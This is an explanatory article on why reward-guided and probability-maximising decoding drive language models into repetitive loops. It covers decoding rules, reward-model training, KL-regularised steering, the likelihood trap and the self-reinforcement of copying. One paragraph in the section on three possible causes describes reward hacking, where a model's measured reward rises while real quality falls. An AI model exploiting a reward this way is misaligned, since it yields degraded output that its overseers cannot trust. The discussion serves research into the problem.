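# Why reward-guided decoding can drive text into repetitive loops

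## What is reward-guided decoding, and what counts as a repetitive loop?

Reward-guided decoding, also called inference-time or test-time alignment, steers a language model while it writes, without changing the model's weights. At each step, a second network, the reward model, scores the candidates for the next word, and the decoder weighs those scores against the language model's own probabilities. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes the method as the inference-time counterpart of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers change a model's weights so that its answers earn higher reward. Reward-guided decoding avoids that training run, and one reward model can guide many language models.

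One suspected side effect of reward-guided decoding is repetition, where the steered text keeps repeating a phrase and never moves on. It isn't obvious that the reward causes this, because language models also loop without a reward model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

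Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define the usual decoding methods. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the model can choose from only four tokens. The table gives each token's chance of selection under each method.

| Token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k (k = 2) | Nucleus (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
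| coffee | 0.48 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| tea | 0.32 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| water | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| gravel | 0.04 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts going and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's unmodified probabilities. Temperature sampling first divides the model's raw scores, called logits, by a chosen number, and a number below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible.

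### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model turns a response into a single number. According to Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, such a model is typically a Transformer (the architecture behind language models themselves) with an extra output layer for the score. The training data are pairs. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt x and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write in this form, averaged over all pairs:

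loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer y⁺. If both responses score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Both scores are for finished responses, so the loss doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones.

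A reward model is a useful but fallible guide. In *ARGS*, one of the best-known experiments with steering, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on a public dataset of 112,000 preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. It picked the answer humans preferred in 74.58% of validation pairs, so it got about one in four wrong.

Some reward models score unfinished work. Wu distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, such as the lines of a mathematical argument.

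### The distribution that steering aims at

If high reward were the only aim, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, however strange that response might be. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the frozen language model under the steering. Write p for the base model's distribution over responses and q for the steered one. The aim is to choose q so as to maximise

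average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence is the average, under q, of log(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts weight on responses to which p gives little probability. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) calls this a canonical objective for test-time alignment. It has an exact solution, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give as

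q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp( w × r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where w = 1/β is the reward weight and Z(x) rescales everything to sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula back into the objective. The objective becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between q and the formula, and that is largest when the two coincide. (The letter β is a trap for anyone comparing papers: Rashid and colleagues use it for the reward weight, the inverse of its meaning here.)

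Wang and colleagues give an example in which a base model assigns one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the rewards are 1 and 2, respectively. With w = 1, the steered probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.23, so the higher-reward response is still less likely. With w = 3, they are about 0.31 and 0.69.

In general, steering multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(w × the difference in reward). If a loop has a lower reward than sound text, exact steering makes the loop less likely relative to that text, and a larger w strengthens the effect. The loop becomes relatively more likely only if its reward is higher. So if steering produces loops that the reward model scores badly, the cause must be how real decoders depart from the exact solution.

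### The token-level rule

They depart from it because they can't compute it exactly in practice. A decoder chooses one token at a time. To find a token's exact probability, it would have to multiply the base model's probability for that token by the average of exp(w × r) over every way the base model might finish the response, and then rescale the result. Rashid and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and only ten tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁵ of them.

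Practical methods replace that average with something cheap. The simplest choice is the one in *ARGS*, where the reward model scores the prefix, meaning the unfinished response up to the current token, with the candidate token added:

score(token) = log p(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix plus token)

At each step, the decoder takes the base model's k most probable tokens. The reward model scores the prefix k times, once with each candidate appended. The decoder adds each candidate's log-probability to w times its reward, then either picks the highest total or samples in proportion to the exponential of the totals. It appends the chosen token and repeats. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and w = 1.5 in their main experiments. Setting w to zero gives ordinary decoding. At w = 1.5, a token half as probable as another gets the higher total if its reward is more than 0.46 higher, which is log 2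 divided by 1.5.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) introduced a similar method earlier, to steer models away from toxic language and towards a chosen sentiment. It adds a weighted reward to the logits of the top k tokens, which amounts to multiplying each token's probability by the exponential of its weighted reward. An important difference is that its reward model was trained on every prefix of each text, not just the complete text. Another family of methods, controlled decoding, trains a value function to predict from a prefix the reward that the finished response will earn. Wang and colleagues describe how this function learns from responses sampled from the base model.

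All these rules only approximate the exact solution. They use a score for a prefix in place of an average over its possible continuations, and Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained only on whole responses may give prefixes arbitrary scores. Greedy selection also takes the top-scoring token every time, whereas the exact solution is a distribution to sample from.

Best-of-N, by comparison, draws N complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so an outcome reward model never scores a prefix. Between token-level guidance and best-of-N are methods that apply the reward after each sentence or reasoning step. A result about one of these settings, or about RLHF, may not hold for another.

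### What counts as a loop

A loop is a stretch of output in which the same token, phrase or sentence recurs with no sign of ending. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) defines the verbatim case exactly. The text consists of an opening, then n complete copies of a unit of L tokens, then possibly the start of another copy. A position is locked if the decoding method gives a probability of exactly one to the token that continues the unit. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes verbatim looping more loosely, as repetition of spans already in the context, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens.

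Some loops are not verbatim. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When listing the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88 while still numbering them correctly. The larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens rewording one fact without resolving it, a pattern the researchers call doom looping.

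Such near-paraphrase loops can turn into verbatim ones. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a small model working on a competition problem about pairing letters repeatedly derived the same fact in different words, then began repeating a single statement. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) grouped sentences by the model's internal representation of them and also found that the sequence of groups began to cycle before the wording did.

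Wordy text is different from a repetitive loop. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which sets out a scale for grading long reports, separates explicit repetition (copied or nearly identical text) from implicit repetition (the same information paraphrased or summarised). A padded answer may contain a lot of implicit repetition, but it still reaches new points and ends. Evidence that a reward model gives long-winded answers higher scores is therefore not evidence that it does the same for loops. Some exact repetition is even correct, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7, which repeats the digits 142857 for ever.

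### Measuring repetition

Most steering experiments measure repetition by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *ARGS* calculates a diversity score by dividing the number of unique n-grams by the total, for n = 2, 3 and 4, and multiplying the three fractions. A text with no repeated pair of tokens scores 1.

The eight tokens "a b a b a b a b" contain seven bigrams, of which only two, "a b" and "b a", are distinct. Only two of the six trigrams and two of the five 4-grams are distinct. The score is the product of these fractions, 2/7 × 2/6 × 2/5, or about 0.04.

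Other measures use the same counts. Deng and Raffel report the number of distinct bigrams and trigrams relative to the length of the text. Rep-n is usually the share of n-grams that are repeats, so unlike the diversity score, it rises as the text becomes more repetitive.

These counts are crude detectors of loops. In the constellation list, the 41 entries that all read "Volans" still score about 0.38 if each entry is four tokens (number, full stop, name, semicolon), because every new number creates new n-grams. A paraphrase loop may score even higher. Averaging scores across responses can also hide loops. If one response in twenty is a total loop with a score near zero and the rest score 0.80, the mean is 0.76, which looks like a slight loss of variety.

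Direct loop detectors avoid some of this but rely on arbitrary thresholds. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. That suits long chains of reasoning, but the *ARGS* experiments capped responses at 128 tokens, and in a response of that length only a repeating unit of five tokens or fewer could meet the criterion. Lazaridis and colleagues instead look for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of the output, or for four consecutive lines with the same content, ignoring list markers. When their detector was compared with human judgement on 81 outputs, 88% of the loops it flagged were real, and it caught 82% of the real loops.

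### Three possible causes

The text alone does not show what caused a loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that several mechanisms inside a language model can produce the same repetitive output, and steering adds more possible causes. Steering does not necessarily make repetition worse, since Khanov and colleagues found that moderate steering generally gave more diverse text than greedy decoding. If reward-guided decoding does drive text into loops, it could do so for any of three reasons, each of which produces different evidence.

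The base model may loop by itself. In that case, loops appear even when the reward weight is zero, and the reward at most fails to break them. On 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, and with no reward steering, Duan and colleagues recorded loops in 62% of responses from one small open reasoning model and in under 5% from Claude Opus 4.1 with its thinking mode on.

Scoring partial responses may mislead the search, because a reward model can rank finished responses sensibly and still misjudge partial ones. If this causes loops, they would become more common as the reward weight rises in token-by-token steering, while best-of-N with the same reward model would show no such increase.

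Another possible cause is that the reward model scores degenerate text too high even when the text is complete. Any method that optimizes the reward, including best-of-N and RLHF, would then favor loops. The symptom is reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while real quality falls. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from over-steering, where the weight is so high that the text degenerates and the measured reward falls too. If the finished loops score lower than the text they replaced, the reward model has ranked them correctly, and the cause must be the base model or the scoring of prefixes.

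## Why is the most probable text often poor text?

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences. The number of tails falls between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. The most probable sequence is therefore also the most repetitive, and it almost never occurs.

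Information theory describes this using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. A sequence is typical if its average surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy, which is the source's long-run average surprisal. The coin's entropy is 0.47 bits per toss. A run of 100 tosses with ten tails averages exactly that, while a run of 100 heads averages only 0.15 bits. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) use a similar coin to explain why very probable text can be dull or repetitive. Greedy decoding would always produce heads from the coin, whereas sampling would produce typical runs.

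The analogy is imperfect because the coin tosses are independent and fixed in number, while a language model's probabilities depend on the text so far, and the text can end at any point.

### Human text is less predictable than decoded text

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 12 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted the passages that ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

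| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

By these numbers, human text was far less probable than the text beam search found, which is evidence against the idea that good text is the most probable and beam search merely fails to find it. Human text rarely stayed at high probability for many tokens before a less predictable, more informative word appeared. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious. However, a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so some of the low perplexity is a result of looping, and perplexity alone doesn't establish which causes the other.

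Beam search also looped much less often than greedy decoding, although its text was slightly more probable. Wider beams reduced repetition further, largely because the passages got shorter. In one example, when the search kept 64 or more partial texts, the output ended immediately after the prompt. A more thorough search for the most probable text may therefore produce no text instead of a loop.

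### The most probable translation is often empty

Finding the most probable text exactly is usually impractical. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But some cases are manageable, and Stahlberg and Byrne solved it for a translation model in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so once their search has one complete translation, it can discard every unfinished translation that is already less probable.

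They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. Quality, measured by BLEU (a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation), fell from 30.3 with a beam search of width 10 to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, which made its translations much better.

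An empty output can be more probable than a good translation. If the good translation has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its total probability is about 0.00002. An end marker with a probability of just 0.0001 at the first step is more probable than that. Consistent with this, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger model reduced the overall share of empty translations to 25.8%.

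Stahlberg and Byrne then restricted exact search to the length of the human translation. On about half of the test set, this scored 37.9, slightly above beam search at 37.0. High probability did no harm there once the output could no longer stop early. However, a translation model has a source sentence that determines most of what it should write, and story generation has no equivalent.

### In open-ended text, quality peaks and then falls

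In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the quality of open-ended text varies with its probability. On a five-point scale, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 GPT-2 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. Over 30 tokens, the length used in the main experiment, that peak corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

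For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74. Another continuation, which soon began copying the prompt word for word, had a log-probability of −14, making it about 10²⁶ times as probable. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

The exact position of the peak is a rough estimate, since it comes from one model and each point on the curve averages only five sentences. A more reliable result is that fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were more probable than the peak. Sampling therefore rarely produces the poor text that lies beyond the peak, whereas maximising probability pushes the output towards it.

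### What beam search and typical sampling reward

If exact search translates worse than beam search, then beam search must be doing something more useful than maximising probability. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked out what that is. For greedy decoding, the simplest case, they consider the text that maximises

log p(text) − λ × Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

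With λ = 0, this is exact search for the most probable text. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes the greedy one, and a version for sets of partial texts gives beam search. The penalty makes the decoder less likely to choose a very improbable token now to get a more probable text overall. An empty translation is an extreme example of such a choice, because it contains one improbable end marker and no further tokens to lower its probability.

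One proposed explanation draws on a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that speakers spread information evenly across a sentence. On 1,000 English–French test sentences, widening the beam in ordinary beam search from 5 to 500 cut BLEU from 36.42 to 14.66. With added penalties for uneven or high surprisal, BLEU stayed at about 36 even with the widest beam.

However, a preference for even surprisal doesn't prevent loops, because a loop's surprisal is also very even, close to zero at every token. In translation, all the candidates have to convey roughly the same information, so the preference selects among real translations. Open-ended text has no such requirement, so a decoder can make surprisal even by repeating itself.

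Typical sampling, a later method, addresses this by rejecting tokens that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising. At each step, it ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the model's current distribution. It keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then samples from those. For the earlier example "She poured herself a cup of", the entropy is 1.14 in natural-log units. The surprisal of "tea" is also 1.14, while that of "coffee", the most probable token, is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.2, the method keeps only "tea".

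The practical gain was small. In a story-writing test, human ratings were 4.15 for typical sampling at that threshold and 4.13 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, each with a standard error of 0.02. The two settings also had the same repetition score. Once the text is looping, entropy is so low that the most predictable token is also the typical one, so typical sampling keeps it.

### Is the model wrong, or is the maximum the wrong target?

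Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model. An empty translation is never right, so a model that ranks it first has failed to learn what a translation must contain. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the search for the most probable translation. They found that a translation model's distribution reproduces various statistics of human translations well, while beam search output deviates from them. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that revisits the dispute, reports that this held for length and n-gram counts. On this view, the most probable translation has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary" and should not be used to judge a model.

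The coin example partly supports Eikema and Aziz, because its most probable run is odd even though its probabilities are exactly right. But 100 heads is a legitimate result, whereas an empty translation is a mistake. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) explains how even a perfectly trained model could rank a mistake first.

Suppose a task has N equally good outputs, but a fraction ε of the training examples are bad, split evenly among ten bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a bad translation is the most probable output only when ε exceeds one third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, a bad abstract is the most probable output once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. So even if only one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable abstract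 is a bad one, although sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only about once in a trillion tries.

Their measurements fit this account. As source sentences got longer, an empty translation became less probable but more likely to rank first, because the probability of each good translation fell faster. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) likewise links the problem to how many answers a task allows, comparing translation with grammar correction, which usually allows fewer.

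Both explanations can be true, but I̶n̶ for loops there is more reason to suspect the model.

Noise in the training data readily explains empty outputs and copied prompts. It explains endless repetition less well, because human text almost never loops. Yet Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives loops high probability. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translations and stories of a fixed length, and found them fluent when the length allowed a full sentence. But they searched only up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop.

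### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions makes its most probable response less likely to be empty. Yoshida and colleagues found the exact most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. It was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Other faults remained, and Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the prompt.

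Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) suggest why such models are less sensitive to the decoding method. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, they estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens and found that alignment training cuts it by a factor of two to five. This makes the most probable text less unusual, just as 100 heads in a row would have a probability of 37% if the coin landed heads 99% of the time. On science and mathematics questions, changing from cautious to unrestricted sampling lowered the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its instruction-tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A smaller instruction-tuned model still lost about a fifth of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues didn't search for the single most probable text, so their results show that the gap between typical and probable text is smaller, but not that the most probable text is good.

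For reasoning problems, some researchers deliberately seek more probable responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power α greater than 1. Lowering the temperature instead adjusts each token without accounting for the text that could follow. *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster version of their method, matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains from choosing likelier responses depend on the model and task (*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, 2026). These methods still sample, and the distribution concentrates on the single most probable response only as α grows without limit (*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, 2026).

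In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that across different questions in a dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. Among responses to the same question, however, probability was a poor guide to correctness, and changing the decoding method to produce more probable responses did not reliably improve accuracy. The same-question result is the relevant one for decoding, since a decoder chooses between responses to one prompt.

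Loops persist in recent models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers recommend temperatures of about 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, after severe compression to two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.6 reduced loops from 28.8% to 18.0% of outputs and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. Compression had damaged the model, so these rates don't carry over to undamaged ones. A smaller compressed model looped almost every time at either temperature. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause it.

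### Greedy steering is still a search for a maximum

A greedy steered decoder picks the token with the highest log p + w × reward. Because it still maximises a score, it can have the same problem as a decoder that maximises probability alone, even when the reward is sound.

In the coin example, a reward model could correctly reward ordinary runs by giving 1 to any complete run with 5 to 15 tails and 0 to every other run. With w = 1.5, exact steering makes a run of 100 heads about four times rarer than before, but that run still has the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward. Its log-probability is −10.5, while the best run with five tails has −21.5 and gains only 1.5 from the reward. The maximum moves to a run with five tails only when w exceeds about 11. Sampling from the steered distribution and maximising over it therefore give opposite results with the same reward and weight.

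*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about the distribution that steering aims at. In a large enough set of samples from it, the average of log p + w × reward is almost certain to be close to a constant. A decoder that maximises this sum for each response pushes it above the usual range, just as 100 heads from a coin biased towards heads is more probable than any ordinary sequence of flips. The experiment used a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, not a steered decoder. Across sets of samples, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93, although individual responses with higher probability tended to have somewhat higher rewards.

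Token-by-token decoding doesn't find the true maximum either, but it has the same bias towards the predictable choice. In the coin example, a greedy decoder with w = 1.5 picks tails only if the reward for tails is at least 1.46 higher than the reward for heads. Smaller differences have no effect, however consistently they favor tails. A sound reward with enough weight can overcome the bias, which fits the gain in diversity that Khanov and colleagues saw with moderate steering. If greedy steering produces loops and sampling with the same reward and weight does not, the search for a maximum is a more likely cause than the reward model.

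## How does a language model become trapped in a loop?

A decoder that searches for high probability favors predictable text, but it isn't obvious why an endlessly repeated sentence should be predictable, since people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, the rate of such repetition is 0.02%. Yet a model trained only on those articles, decoding greedily from a passage about the Moon, wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over.

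### Each copy makes the next one more likely

The crater example comes from *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), in which Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how repetition changes a model's probabilities. They pasted up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context and recorded the probability the model gave to each token of each copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they would compare the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

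In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off, as did the share of repeated tokens that were the model's first choice, which greedy decoding would therefore write. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even for the random strings, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense.

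When a sentence was more probable to begin with, its probability rose faster and levelled off higher. Greedy decoding therefore tends to write the sentences most prone to repetition. However, because the researchers supplied the copies themselves, the experiment measures how strongly a loop sustains itself, not how often a model starts one.

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they rise in the same way. They apply to a decoder that samples from the model's probabilities.

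| Copies so far | Chance of another copy | Chance of leaving | Chance of still looping after this pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.12 |

If the chance of another copy stayed at 0.30, about one text in 1,400 would keep looping through all six passes. Because the chance rises, about one in eight does. Most texts that escape the loop do so early, and a text still looping after the third pass has an 83% chance of looping through the next three.

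Greedy decoding gets stuck in a loop sooner than sampling does. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of about 0.89, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.30. Sampling would then produce something else 70% of the time on the first pass, but greedy decoding is certain to repeat the sentence because each of its tokens is the most likely next token.

### Repetition in the training data

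Fu, Lam and colleagues traced loops to the statistics of ordinary language in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020). They modelled text as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Under greedy decoding, each word is then always followed by the same next word. Because the vocabulary is finite, a text that doesn't end must eventually repeat a word, and from there it follows the same path forever. This happens sooner if many different words are very likely to be followed by the same word, which they call a high-inflow word.

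A real language model takes far more than one word into account. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, a greedy decoder must also repeat itself eventually, but it could write up to about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ tokens first. More seriously, a Markov chain can't show self-reinforcement, because the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same however many copies came before. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose probabilities vary from step to step. But they assume the variations average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement pushes the probabilities in one direction.

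Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how training data affects repetition. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how many repeated word pairs they contained, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in the data more than tenfold.

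Repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on complete datasets but blocked attention to a random 60% of the phrases that occurred more than once in a text. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets a prediction draw on earlier tokens. In a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens. These are the results for Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding.

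| Training | Repeated word pairs in output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens blocked | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases blocked | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.56% | |

Blocking repeated phrases removed most of the repetition, and the control shows that this was not simply an effect of blocking attention. But the model also predicted human text less well, because copying is often useful. For example, an article about generals mentions generals repeatedly. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such topic words from a normally trained model, the words became much less probable.

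The experiment used the same training text in every condition and changed only the model's opportunity to learn from repeated phrases. The results indicate that loops depend on a learned tendency to copy, and that ordinary human writing contains enough repetition for a model to learn it.

Li and colleagues also found that the high-inflow explanation largely reduces to this one. Fu and colleagues' proposed remedy, merging high-inflow word pairs into single tokens, lowered the share of repeated pairs in the output from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that recurred within a text lowered it to 43.62%, although this affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.41%.

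### Copying circuits

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that do the copying. Each layer of a Transformer has many attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. Some, called induction heads, complete patterns that appeared earlier in the text. If "ruthenium complexes" has already appeared and the text reaches "ruthenium" again, an induction head finds the earlier "ruthenium" and raises the probability of "complexes". Every extra copy of a sentence provides another match, which may be why the probability of repetition keeps growing.

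Individual neurons also contribute. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui identified neurons associated with repetition and forced them to activate while models continued 100 texts that contained no repetition. This made more of the texts repetitive than activating randomly selected neurons did. But activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, so a fairly unspecific disturbance can cause a model to start repeating itself.

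The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) connects these findings in one account, in which induction heads pass on a copying signal, neurons in the middle layers detect the repeated pattern, and neurons in the higher layers amplify the copying. This account is compatible with the one based on training data, since training builds the circuits.

### How a loop begins

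Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not what causes the first repeat. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. They asked models to list 25 items when far fewer existed, such as the five colors of the Olympic rings. They decoded greedily and classified each answer as correct, invented or repeated.

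In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share the same training data, small models often repeated earlier answers, while larger ones more often invented new ones. Longer training and instruction tuning also made models repeat less and invent more. But within a single list, models went from correct answers to invented ones and then to repeats. The list of constellations that filled up with "Volans" fits this pattern.

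These prompts required 25 answers, which left the models little choice. The uncertainty is also about facts, not the next token, since a model that is already looping assigns the next token a probability close to one. A lack of knowledge could therefore explain how a loop starts, but not why it is so hard to leave.

Pipis and colleagues show how a similar problem can arise in reasoning. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and go back to an earlier point 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn. But if the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the right one, it can do no better than divide the 70% equally, giving each step 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

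A small Transformer trained on a path-finding task with these proportions often shuttled between the same two points under greedy decoding. It found the right path only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate test on a real reasoning model, the larger model that had served as its teacher took over the text just before a loop began and continued it greedily. The larger model made progress without looping, so the text up to that point had not made the loop inevitable.

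### Repetition as evidence about the text

Continuing a loop might even be the correct prediction, although a human author would stop. Human authors rarely write the same sentence ten times in a row, so a text that contains such a run is unlikely to be ordinary prose. It may be a corrupted file or a page of test data, where the sentence will probably appear again.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this inference can make another repeat almost certain. If one document in a thousand repeats a phrase forever, and each occurrence in the others has a 30% chance of leading to another, then the chance of a repeat is about 30% when the phrase first appears. After three repeats it is only 33%, but it rises to 71% after six and above 99% after ten. On this account, a better model would start fewer loops but wouldn't necessarily escape them more easily.

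Pipis and colleagues provide some support for this. When they replaced 0.1% of the training examples in their path-finding task with endless loops, the model's probability of going back rose towards one as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. However, Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia model showed strong self-reinforcement even though it had seen hardly any whole sentences repeated consecutively. It may have extended the habit of copying words and phrases to whole sentences.

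### What a comparison of 17 models can decide

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compares 17 existing models, whereas experiments that change the training data usually involve a few models that the researchers train themselves. The test gives a model two random tokens, appends its most probable next token, drops the oldest token and repeats. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 starting pairs per model and counted how many ended with the model predicting the same token over and over.

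The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are Transformers of similar size trained on the same corpus. The difference between the two families persisted in models up to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. On this measure, a model's training corpus and size don't determine whether it gets stuck.

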